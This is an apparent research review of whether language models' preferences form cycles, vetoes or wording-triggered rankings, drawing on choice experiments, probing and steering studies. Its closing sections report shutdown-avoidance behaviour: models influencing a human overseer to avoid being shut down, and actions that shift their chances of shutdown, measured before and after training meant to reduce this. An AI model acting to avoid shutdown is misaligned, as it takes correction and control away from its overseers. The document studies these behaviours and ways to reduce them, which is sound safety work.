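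The increases were also too large for a small-improvement test. If GPT-4o kept answering "A" at $3,100, $3,500 and $4,000, that would suggest a gap in its preferences, or a single scale on which it ignores small differences. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) has a design that could be adapted for this. It arranges seven statements in a graded ladder and compares each with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. For an indifferent model, the win rate should jump as the ladder passes the comparison statement. A gap would appear as several rungs in a row with no settled choice, although a noisy model with a single ranking could produce a similar gradual rise.

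Decisiveness is a poor measure of completeness because a rule for breaking ties can make a model's preferences seem complete. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the preferences described in a question didn't settle the answer, models tended to make predictable assumptions, such as completing a partial list in alphabetical order. An agent that put everything it couldn't compare in alphabetical order would pass any forced-choice test of completeness and transitivity.

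In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on the country. When they asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, its answers ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the neutral answer for every pair. This was not an exact replication, because they averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated how many lives in one country GPT-4o would trade for lives in another. But it shows how much the result can depend on the scale.

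GPT-4o might have given the neutral answers because it values the lives equally, has no preference, or learned in training not to rank lives by nationality. Adding one life to one side would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that valued all lives equally would then choose the larger number.

Models can still show a ranking when they are offered a neutral option. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting claims from different kinds of source, with "Can't be answered" as an available response. Most models still picked a claim in the majority of cases. Their rankings of the sources were all transitive, and 11 of the 13 were the same as when the models had to pick a claim. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offers both "Equal" and "Depends", which could in principle separate a tie from a missing preference. However, how a model labels its own preferences is weaker evidence than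 how it responds to a small improvement in one option.

Khan and colleagues also found that trivial format changes shifted five leading models' answers to opinion surveys. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often shifted the average response by more than the standard deviation between countries in human surveys. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o's utilities barely changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options. The two results are compatible because utilities for very different outcomes can stay highly correlated even if many close comparisons flip, and because Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options before comparing utilities.

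### Rankings and cycles that come from the order of the options

Position alone can create an apparent ranking or cycle. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If the experimenter lists x before y, y before z, and x before z, the model will seem to rank them x, y, z. If the experimenter lists z before x instead, the model's preferences will seem to form a stable cycle, and repeating the questions in the same order won't reveal the mistake.

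The habit of favouring a text by its position can be strong. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 runs in which older models chose between two texts. Depending on the run, they picked the first text in 11% to 92% of trials. In two runs of the same test on the same day, GPT-3.5 picked it 11% and 49% of the time.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much the order of the two options matters for cycles. They asked five models from 2025 which of two wrongs was worse, such as setting traps to kill stray cats or spraying graffiti on a courthouse. The wrongs came in six sets, from severe to mild, and each set had one wrong for each of seven moral principles. The models saw each pair in both orders. The researchers read the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" instead of sampling answers, so their results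 contain no sampling noise.

In 36 of the 60 cases, the more probable answers formed a transitive ranking. Only 0.24% of all possible patterns on seven options are transitive, so the answers were far from random. But reversing the order changed the ranking, or which trios violated transitivity, in 26 of the 30 comparisons. In one set, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm first in one order and second to last in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, but it gave the same result in both orders for only three of its six sets.

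When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For three of these models, the average ranking matched none of the 12 rankings that went into it. Mazeika and colleagues' utilities could have the same problem, because they also come from pooled answers. Averaging over orders makes sense if position adds a similar bias to every comparison, but it is misleading if the order changes which ranking the model uses, because the average may then be a ranking the model never follows. We can't tell which is true from Wasson and colleagues' average, because it also mixes six different sets of wrongs.

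Their models answered without first writing out any reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models that do.

### One draw or a majority vote

Even without these artefacts, the way a language model produces an answer affects what its choice frequencies mean. The network computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then draws one at random. If "A" has a probability of 70%, the model answers "A" in about 70% of samples. This is more like letting one randomly picked voter decide for a group in which 70% prefer A than like holding a majority vote, which would choose A every time.

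If a network contained the three Condorcet voters and gave each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes, it would choose as if one voter, picked at random, decided each time. The three frequencies in the cycle would then add up to 2, the most the mixture model allows.

The result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how closely the draw follows the network's probabilities. At temperature T, a choice between two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p becomes

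p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

For the same three voters, this gives:

| Temperature | Frequency of each choice in the cycle | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 0 (always the most probable answer) | 100% | 3.0 |

The network is the same in every row, but an observer who used a low temperature would reject the mixture model and might attribute to the network a vote that came from the sampling software. Asking each question many times and keeping only the more common answer leads to the same mistake, because that is also a majority vote. The mixture test should use a temperature of 1, although training might already have sharpened the network's probabilities in a similar way.

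When we ask all three questions in one conversation, a third of conversations will contain a cycle if the model draws a voter separately for each answer, and none will if it selects one ranking at the start. An absence of cycles would be hard to interpret, however, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input and may make its later answers consistent with them.

A model that reasons in writing before it answers could decide by majority vote among criteria. It might list three criteria, write that x is better on two of them, and choose x. The counting would then take place in the text, where an observer could read it, and the model might make the same choice almost every time.

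Wasson and colleagues tested the mixture model at a temperature of 1, and it fitted only 13 of their 60 cases. This suggests that drawing one ranking per answer doesn't describe most of these choices. But the probabilities were exact, so even a tiny violation counted as a failure. A position bias that varied from pair to pair could have caused such violations.

### Several rankings without several goals

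In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) make the strongest case that models draw on more than one ranking. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from lists of 50 items and asked which joke was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which city had more people, or which isotope had the longer half-life. They worded the questions four ways, presented the items in both orders, and labelled them with random letters.

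Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one ranking with random noise could explain the answers. If a model usually picks x over y and y over z, their test requires it to pick x over z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The models violated this condition more than noise would predict, even within a single wording and a single order. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

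Failing the test doesn't rule out a single ranking of average utilities, because the test assumes that every item is equally noisy, while Mazeika and colleagues' formula lets the noise vary. For example, if x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3 for x and 0.5 for the others, the agent picks x over y 63% of the time, y over z 92% and x over z 74%, and so fails the test. Unequal noise can't make the more frequent choices in each pair form a cycle, so the athlete example would be better evidence against a single ranking, but it is one trio out of 19,600.

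Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five rankings, with some noise. It predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, and often better. The estimated number of rankings varied widely. For Gemma 4 31B, it was one on the car dilemmas but about three on the jokes, while for DeepSeek-R1 14B it was 4.9 on the dilemmas. The highest estimates are doubtful, because in simulations the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five.

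The factual questions serve as a control. For four of the seven models, it took several rankings to describe their choices about city populations. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings put Denver third among the 50 cities, while its main ranking put Denver 41st. Rival goals seem unlikely to explain this. Chawla and colleagues attribute it to persistent confusion about particular cities, and suggest that several rankings reflect rival values only when the question is about values. But their method finds the same kind of pattern in both cases, so showing that the causes differ requires evidence other than the choices. They acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the rankings, and claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings.

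### Cycles when models judge answers

Developers often use a language model as a judge to compare two answers to the same instruction, and these judges produce cycles too. According to *ELSPR* (2025), even GPT-4's judgments contained significant cycles, and trying six prompt templates reduced them only slightly. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer violations of transitivity in GPT-4o than in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. These models are now old, but the problems of interpretation remain.

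A judge that weighs accuracy, clarity and length might favour whichever answer wins on two of the three, which would support inferring a majority vote from its cycles. The order of the answers and noise are obvious alternative explanations, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) lists earlier work that found order effects and cycles together. If the judge scores each answer separately and the experimenter compares the scores, no cycle is possible, whatever happens inside the judge.

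Some cycles also come from pooling. If a judge ranks three systems differently on coding, history and poetry questions, the pooled results can form a cycle, just as majority votes can, even if the ranking within each subject is consistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) avoids this problem by looking for cycles within a single instruction.

### Wording and menus

Two studies from 2024 found framing effects in language models comparable to those in people, according to *CogBias* (2026). In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models two versions of a voting task with the same incentives. The models chose one option in 4% of trials when the wording was instrumental and in 69% when it was cooperative.

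Triggered rules would produce this kind of result, with one rule for self-interest and another for cooperation. But an agent with a single goal might also change its vote if the outcome depends on how many others vote the same way, because cooperative wording is a reason to expect more of them to cooperate. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling the models how everyone else will vote.

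*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether more information removes the framing effect that Tversky and Kahneman found when they described the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Six models could open up to four cards with further details before choosing. The gap in choices between the two wordings shrank in most models, but it was clearly within 10 percentage points in only two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. Two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points.

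All six models answered without reasoning. The same paper cites a 2026 finding by Ge and colleagues that reasoning models are largely insensitive to this kind of framing. If so, the effect may come from a single evaluator that works out the amounts only when it reasons, as some people seem to do. Alternatively, reasoning models might recognise a famous puzzle, or reasoning might trigger a different rule. A new problem with unfamiliar numbers would test whether recognition explains the finding.

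A bias towards options early in a list can look like a menu effect if the bias changes with the list's length. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that as menus grew, up to 160 options, models increasingly favoured options near the start. Suppose a model with no preferences picks the first of two options 55% of the time, but picks the first, second and third of three options 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Adding c to the end of a list containing a and b then raises the odds of a against b from 1.2 to 2. Averaging over every possible order would remove the difference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets out a suitable measure, which compares the odds between two options before and after the menu grows.

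### A protocol for separating the three signatures

An experiment could combine these checks. The experimenter should choose the options in advance, so that nobody can search thousands of trios for a cycle, and include some factual questions as a control. The steps would be:

1. Ask about each pair many times in new conversations, at a temperature of 1. Fifty answers give a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points.
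2. Swap the positions of the options and change their labels. Analyse each order separately before averaging.
3. Paraphrase the question several ways without changing the facts, and look for a transitive ranking within each wording.
4. Give the model one option and let it swap for the other or keep what it has. Then start with the other option. Include some swaps for something plainly better, because a model that always says "keep" may just be cautious.
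5. Add a small improvement to each option, and compare x⁺ with x, y⁺ with y, and each option in one pair with each in the other.
6. Repeat any violation that remains with new options that involve the same trade-offs.

The three structures predict different results:

| Test | Majority vote | Vetoes | Rules triggered by wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices, one wording | The same cycle keeps appearing | No settled choice between some options | One transitive ranking |
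| New positions and wordings | The cycle remains | The same pairs stay unsettled | The ranking changes with the trigger, in the same way each time |
| Offer to keep the current option | Accepts every swap around the cycle | Refuses to swap x for y or y for x | Swaps according to the active ranking |
| Small improvements | The cycle usually remains | Takes x⁺ over x, but still won't swap x⁺ for y or y for x⁺ | Takes x⁺ over x under every wording |

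The first column assumes the network settles each vote before it produces an answer. If sampling picks one voter at a time, the cycle will appear only as a tendency, and the model will accept some swaps in both directions. A stable cycle could also come from a single chooser who ignores small differences, so to rule this out the experimenter would also have to widen the gaps between the options. A model could also have learned any of these patterns by imitating human answers.

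None of these studies ran all six steps. Chawla and colleagues came closest, with repeated choices, both orders, four wordings and random labels. But their models always had to choose, and they didn't test small improvements. Khan and colleagues offered a neutral answer without improving either option, and *Incoherent Values?* graded its statements but forced a choice. Comparing ten options in pairs, with four wordings, both orders and 50 answers per question, takes 18,000 one-word replies, and steps 4 to 6 would multiply that only a few times, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle.

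## Looking inside trained networks

Even an experiment with all six steps would not rule out every explanation, because a network can learn to reproduce a committee's choices without containing a committee. But with a network, unlike with a student, researchers can read every number computed on the way to an answer, change some of those numbers, and see which choices change.

### What each structure predicts

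Each of the three Condorcet voters opposes exactly one preference in the cycle. If an experimenter removes a voter, the other two agree on the preference that voter opposed and cancel out on the rest:

| Voter removed | x against y | y against z | z against x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (x, y, z) | Tie | Tie | z wins |
| 2 (y, z, x) | x wins | Tie | Tie |
| 3 (z, x, y) | Tie | y wins | Tie |

A different preference survives each time. Failing to find this pattern would be only weak evidence against voting, because the network might contain spare copies of the voters. With two copies of each voter, every preference in the cycle wins 4–2. Removing one copy of voter 1 changes the votes to 3–2, 3–2 and 4–1, so the whole cycle survives.

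If every member of a committee has a veto, removing a member removes only objections, so the agent should still accept every swap it used to accept, and some new ones. For example, John and David as a committee have no preference between anchovy and mushroom, or between anchovy and pepperoni. Without John, the agent would prefer anchovy to both, and without David it would prefer both to anchovy. A single eater who ignores small differences would also accept more swaps if something lowered her threshold. But on the scale that reproduces John and David's choices, anchovy lies between mushroom and pepperoni, so she would come to prefer anchovy to mushroom and pepperoni to anchovy.

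The prediction about vetoes fails if some members are indifferent. In Wentworth's first example, the committee swaps cheese for pepperoni only because one member prefers pepperoni, so removing him would end that swap.

If wording triggers one of two rules, holding the trigger in one position should make the framing effect disappear. Fixing the reference point would also remove the effect if the agent instead has a single evaluator that counts gains and losses from that point. The experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by damaging parts of the agent. Breaking one rule should change choices under only one wording, while breaking the evaluator's formula should change them under both. The experimenter could also move the reference point gradually and check whether the choice switches where the formula predicts.

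### Probing, ablation and steering

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe tries to predict something from these numbers with a weighted sum:

prediction = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. The researcher fits w and b on some examples and tests them on others. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network might not use it.

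Ablation switches off part of a network, for instance by setting its activations to zero. The network may never normally produce a zero there, so researchers sometimes use activations from a different input instead, which they call resampling. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen vector v (a list of numbers) to the activations h while the network is running, so that h becomes h + cv, where c sets the strength.

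*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found that linear probes could detect which values a language model was expressing, but that the probes' weights were not necessarily the most effective direction for steering those values. Subtracting the average activations in one condition from those in another seemed to give a better direction. A researcher who wants to know whether a network uses what a probe detects therefore has to intervene on the network.

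### The maze network

Alex Turner, who co-developed shard theory, supervised an early attempt to find an agent's goals inside its network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 area in the top right corner. When Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right.

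Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner forked, to find out whether the situation determined which one the network went to. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the length of the path from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork mattered even after allowing for the length of the path, although only the path affects how many steps the network has to take. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has several goals and that seeing cheese nearby activates one of them. A single rule that weighed the cheese against the corner, and gave more weight to cheese that looked close, would also fit these figures.

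A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high values moved with the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

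When Mini and colleagues set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, the network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze instead of the real cheese. They measured this control by the average probability of each step along the direct path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese gave a higher probability still, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. An experimenter who removed only these 11 channels could therefore underestimate how much the cheese affected the network's choices.

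These edits may have changed the network's representation of the maze without changing its goals. Mini and colleagues also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but the effect was often the same as hiding the cheese. Adding it made no difference.

The evidence for two influences is better. A second vector, calculated by extending the maze further towards the top right, drew the network towards that corner when the researchers added it, though subtracting it didn't keep the network away. When they both added this vector and subtracted the cheese vector, they got both effects, so they could adjust the pull of the corner and the pull of the cheese separately. We would expect this if the network had two goals, but we would also expect it of the flat-buyer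 who adds up her scores, since an experimenter could change what she thinks of the light without affecting what she thinks of the quiet.

None of these interventions held a trigger fixed. When the researchers transplanted activations from a maze with cheese near the corner, the network went to that cheese's location. When the cheese in the source maze was far from the corner, the network ignored its location. The transplanted location was therefore subject to the same conditions as real cheese. This suggests that the 11 channels supply information to the mechanism that chooses between cheese and corner. That mechanism might be a switch or a comparison of two strengths.

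### One utility scale or several

In language models, researchers have mostly looked for a single scale. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities that reproduced most of their models' forced choices. They also trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the model's activations for that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as accurately as the fitted utilities did, and they took this as evidence that the models represent utilities internally.

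But the probes would also succeed if a model had several scales. Suppose that the activations contain the scores of three subagents, and that a linear probe could read each of them: u₁ = w₁ · h, u₂ = w₂ · h and u₃ = w₃ · h. Then

(u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/3 = ((w₁ + w₂ + w₃)/3) · h

so another linear probe could read their average, even if the network never calculated it. A probe that gives each outcome one fixed number also can't represent a cycle. It can show that a single scale fits well, but the researcher would have to look for the separate scores, and remove them one at a time, to find out whether the scale was made of parts.

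Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, went further by changing the activations as well as reading them. They had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks to complete, and fitted a utility to each task. The 6,000 tasks included maths problems, ordinary requests and harmful ones. They trained a probe on 4,000 of these tasks to predict the utilities from the activations. On held-out tasks, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they left a whole topic out of the training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

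They call the probe's list of weights the preference vector. To steer Gemma, they added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. At the strongest setting they report, this raised the probability of choosing the favoured task to about 99%, and reversing the signs lowered it to about 1%. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The preference vector worked about equally well when one task was harmful and the other benign, even though we might expect a subagent that cared about harm to resist the steering in that case.

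This is good evidence that the preference vector affects choices, but it doesn't rule out a committee of subagents. Any agent that gives one answer has to combine the outputs of its parts somewhere, and the vector might act after that point. If so, steering could control the choice without revealing anything about the parts. In Gemma, steering worked mainly in layers 17 to 26, so finding separate subagents might require searching earlier in the network.

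The vector may also represent something broader than preference, something like "good" or "right" that the models use both to judge statements and to choose tasks. The same probe scored true statements higher than false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen.

### Personas as triggers

Gilg and colleagues also asked the models to adopt personas, including an evil one. An observer who treats each persona as a trigger might infer from the choices that each one switches on its own ranking. The models could implement these rankings with a separate evaluator for each persona, or with one evaluator that receives different inputs.

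To test this, the researchers took the probe they had trained on Gemma's default persona, the helpful assistant, and applied it to Gemma's activations under the evil persona. They compared replies that fulfilled harmful requests with replies that fulfilled benign requests on the same topics. On average, the harmful replies scored 4.52 lower under the assistant persona but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. As a check, the researchers trained a similar probe on a separate network that only encodes the content of text. It still scored the harmful replies 1.01 lower under the evil persona, so the content of the conversation didn't seem to explain the reversal.

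The probe also predicted choices between tasks under other personas. Its predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's utilities, even though the assistant's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with them. A probe that only tracked the assistant's preferences should have done worse than chance. Among seven personas, a probe trained on any one predicted the utilities of each of the others better than the first persona's own utilities did. Steering with the assistant's vector also changed choices under six other personas, moving the average probability of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to 95%.

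These results favour a partly shared evaluator over completely separate ones. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities, and each probe was biased towards the persona it was trained on. Gilg and colleagues also found no clear sign of underlying preferences common to all the personas. They argue against the alternative explanation that the vector measures how well a task complies with the persona's instructions, because steering could make a model choose a task that went against those instructions.

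Personas also differ somewhat from frames, because telling a model to be evil asks it to choose differently, while rewording "keep £200 of the £600" as "lose £400" shouldn't affect its choice. *CogBias* cites evidence that training models to follow instructions sometimes makes them more sensitive to gain and loss wording, so comparing the same model before and after that training might be a good way to look for the cause.

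An experimenter could apply Gilg and colleagues' methods to the two wordings. The experimenter would first check whether the preference vector gives the certain £200 a higher score under "keep" than under "lose", then replace activations from the "lose" wording with those from the "keep" wording, layer by layer, to find where this changes the choice. If the substituted activations carry a reference point, they should also affect gambles with other amounts in the way the single evaluator's formula predicts. If they only turn on a cautious rule, there is no reason to expect the formula to fit.

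### Incomplete preferences without designed vetoes

Thornley's work on shutdown tests the inference from the opposite direction, by training agents to show a pattern of choices specified in advance. His target is an agent that has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. For example, it would prefer a short run worth 7 points to one worth 6, and a long run worth 10 points to one worth 8, but it would have no preference between either short run and either long run.

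A single scale with a threshold can't produce this pattern of two ranked pairs, but two vetoers could. Both would prefer more points in runs of the same length. One would rank every short run above every long run, and the other would do the reverse. An observer might conclude that the agent contains one part that favors shutting down early and another that favors continuing.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, produced the behaviour with a reward scheme instead. Their agents collected coins on a small grid, which also contained a button that postponed the end of the run. Each agent played the same grid many times, and its reward for collecting a coin of value c in run i was

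λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so choosing the same length repeatedly lowers the reward. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run ten times in a row. Choosing it again would multiply the reward by 0.59, while choosing the short run would multiply it by 1.69.

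An agent that always collected the best coins available for its chosen length would earn 15.9 over 32 runs if it chose the same length every time, and 32.7 on average if it chose between the two lengths at random with equal probability. It would earn slightly more, 32.9, by alternating between them, so the scheme works only if the agent can't tell what it chose in earlier runs. Thornley and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, the best policy is to make each length equally likely and then collect as much as possible.

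Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 1 if both are equally likely and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. On the main grid, the agents averaged a neutrality of 0.99 and collected 90% of the coins available for the lengths they chose. Agents with an ordinary reward averaged 0.20 and collected 94%.

We know exactly what these first agents contained because each was a table rather than a neural network. The table listed the probabilities of moving up, down, left or right, given the agent's position and which coins and buttons remained. Nothing in it ranked outcomes or vetoed anything.

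However, choosing at random on one grid could also be a sign of indifference. Thornley and colleagues ran something close to a small-improvement test. They removed the division by m and varied one coin's value from 0.01 to 100 while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, but they trained new agents for each value, so no single agent had to respond to an improvement. A score of 0.5 is also easy to reach, since an agent can get it while choosing the same length 89% of the time.

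### Random run lengths in neural networks

A neural network can be tested on new prizes without retraining. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained networks with the same reward on 976 grids and tested them on 200 that were not variants of any training grid. With two training algorithms, the networks had average neutrality scores of 0.75 and 0.77, compared with 0 for networks trained with the ordinary reward. On the test grids, the ordinary networks collected 67% and 64% of the coins available for their chosen lengths. The networks trained with the new reward collected 74%, perhaps because choosing at random made them less likely to memorise the training grids.

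*Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that this measure of performance is relative to the length of the run. Suppose a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers one worth 4. An agent that chooses between the two lengths with equal probability and then plays perfectly collects 3 on average. It gets a perfect score, although it could have collected 4 every time.

Cullen and colleagues also gave the language model Llama-3.2-3B written versions of the task. After training with the ordinary reward, it chose the long run with the larger coin in all 1,000 test questions. After training with the new reward, it chose that option in 436 questions and the best short run in the other 564.

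The latest version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* uses two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and more varied tasks, such as writing a policy memo. Each of the 2,048 training questions offered a better and a worse result for both a short and a long run. On 500 questions about new kinds of task, the results before and after training were:

| Model | Probability of a long run, before | Probability of a long run, after | Neutrality, before | Neutrality, after |
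|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% | 48.7% | 0.009 | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9% | 50.2% | 0.709 | 0.999 |

The researchers calculated neutrality for each question before averaging, so a score this close to 1 means that the models gave the two lengths nearly equal probabilities on almost every question. Indifference can't easily explain this. If a model valued a short run worth 7 and a long run worth 10 equally, it should have chosen the long run more often in questions where the gap was wider. But these questions offered all four results at once. A full test for the two ranked pairs would also offer them two at a time, such as the worse short run against the better long one.

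An observer who saw only these choices could reasonably argue for two vetoers. But whether training created such parts can't be determined from the models' outputs alone, because a network could give the same outputs by finding the best option of each length and assigning each a probability of one half. Offering swaps could also help distinguish these explanations, since a network that had learned to split its choices might accept about half of the swaps.

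### Choices between gambles

The same models also faced questions in which the run's length was uncertain. In one, a model writing a speech had a 60% chance of a short run, in which it would score 4, and a 40% chance of a long run, in which it would score 9. It could take an action that changed the chances to 30% and 70% but lowered the scores to 3 and 8. The action raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, even though the model scores one point less at either length.

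Training on run lengths lowered the average probability of such actions from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Such an action was each model's most likely answer to more than half the questions before training and to fewer than 1% afterwards. An earlier test with Llama-3.2-3B used 100 questions in which the model could avoid shutdown by influencing a human overseer. The model did so 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% after the new training.

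Theory predicts a change in this direction. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that agents with the target preferences, under some further conditions, ignore the probability of each run length when they choose between gambles that could lead to the same lengths, and instead add up the utility they would get in each length. In the speech example, if utility equals the score, leaving the probabilities alone gives 4 + 9 = 13 and taking the action gives 3 + 8 = 11, so the agent doesn't take the action.

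This rule makes it harder to infer vetoes, because it is equivalent to having one subagent for each run length and adding their scores. Suppose a different action raised the score in a short run from 4 to 6 but lowered it in a long run from 9 to 8. An agent that added the scores would take that action, because the total would rise from 13 to 14, but a committee in which each length's subagent had a veto would refuse. An agent could therefore look like a committee with vetoes when it chose between runs it was certain to get, and like an adder when it chose between gambles. The main test can't distinguish adding from vetoing, because the actions it offers make both short and long runs worse.

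Two networks can also learn different rules from the same training. In one set of control questions, influencing shutdown improved the score for each length, so an agent following either rule should have done it. Qwen tended to, but Llama tended not to, even when influencing shutdown had no downside. Llama may have learned something cruder, such as a general tendency to avoid changing when it shuts down. On the main test, this would have been easy to mistake for the intended rule.

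### Networks with known parts

None of these experiments started with a network known to vote, veto or switch between rules and tested whether an observer could identify that structure from its choices. Such a test seems feasible with small networks. An experimenter could train three networks to score the same options differently, then combine them by majority vote, by unanimity, or with a switch that depends on how the choice is worded. For comparison, the experimenter could build a single chooser that ignores small differences, and train ordinary networks to copy the choices of each of these systems. A second researcher, who didn't know which system was which, would try to identify the structures first from choices alone and then with access to the activations.

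Choices alone can't distinguish a perfect copy from the original, but they might distinguish voting from vetoes or a switch. Access to the activations should help with the copies, if the researcher can find the relevant parts. The experimenter could make this harder in stages, for example by adding spare copies of each subagent or training the whole network further so that its parts are no longer separate.

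A researcher could also start with the models that learned to randomise run lengths, and look for one direction in their activations that favours short runs and another that favours long ones, then remove each in turn. If the directions act as vetoers, removing the one that favours short runs should make the model always choose the long run, and removing the other should make it always choose the short one. If the model has simply learned to give the best option of each length equal probability, there may be no such directions.
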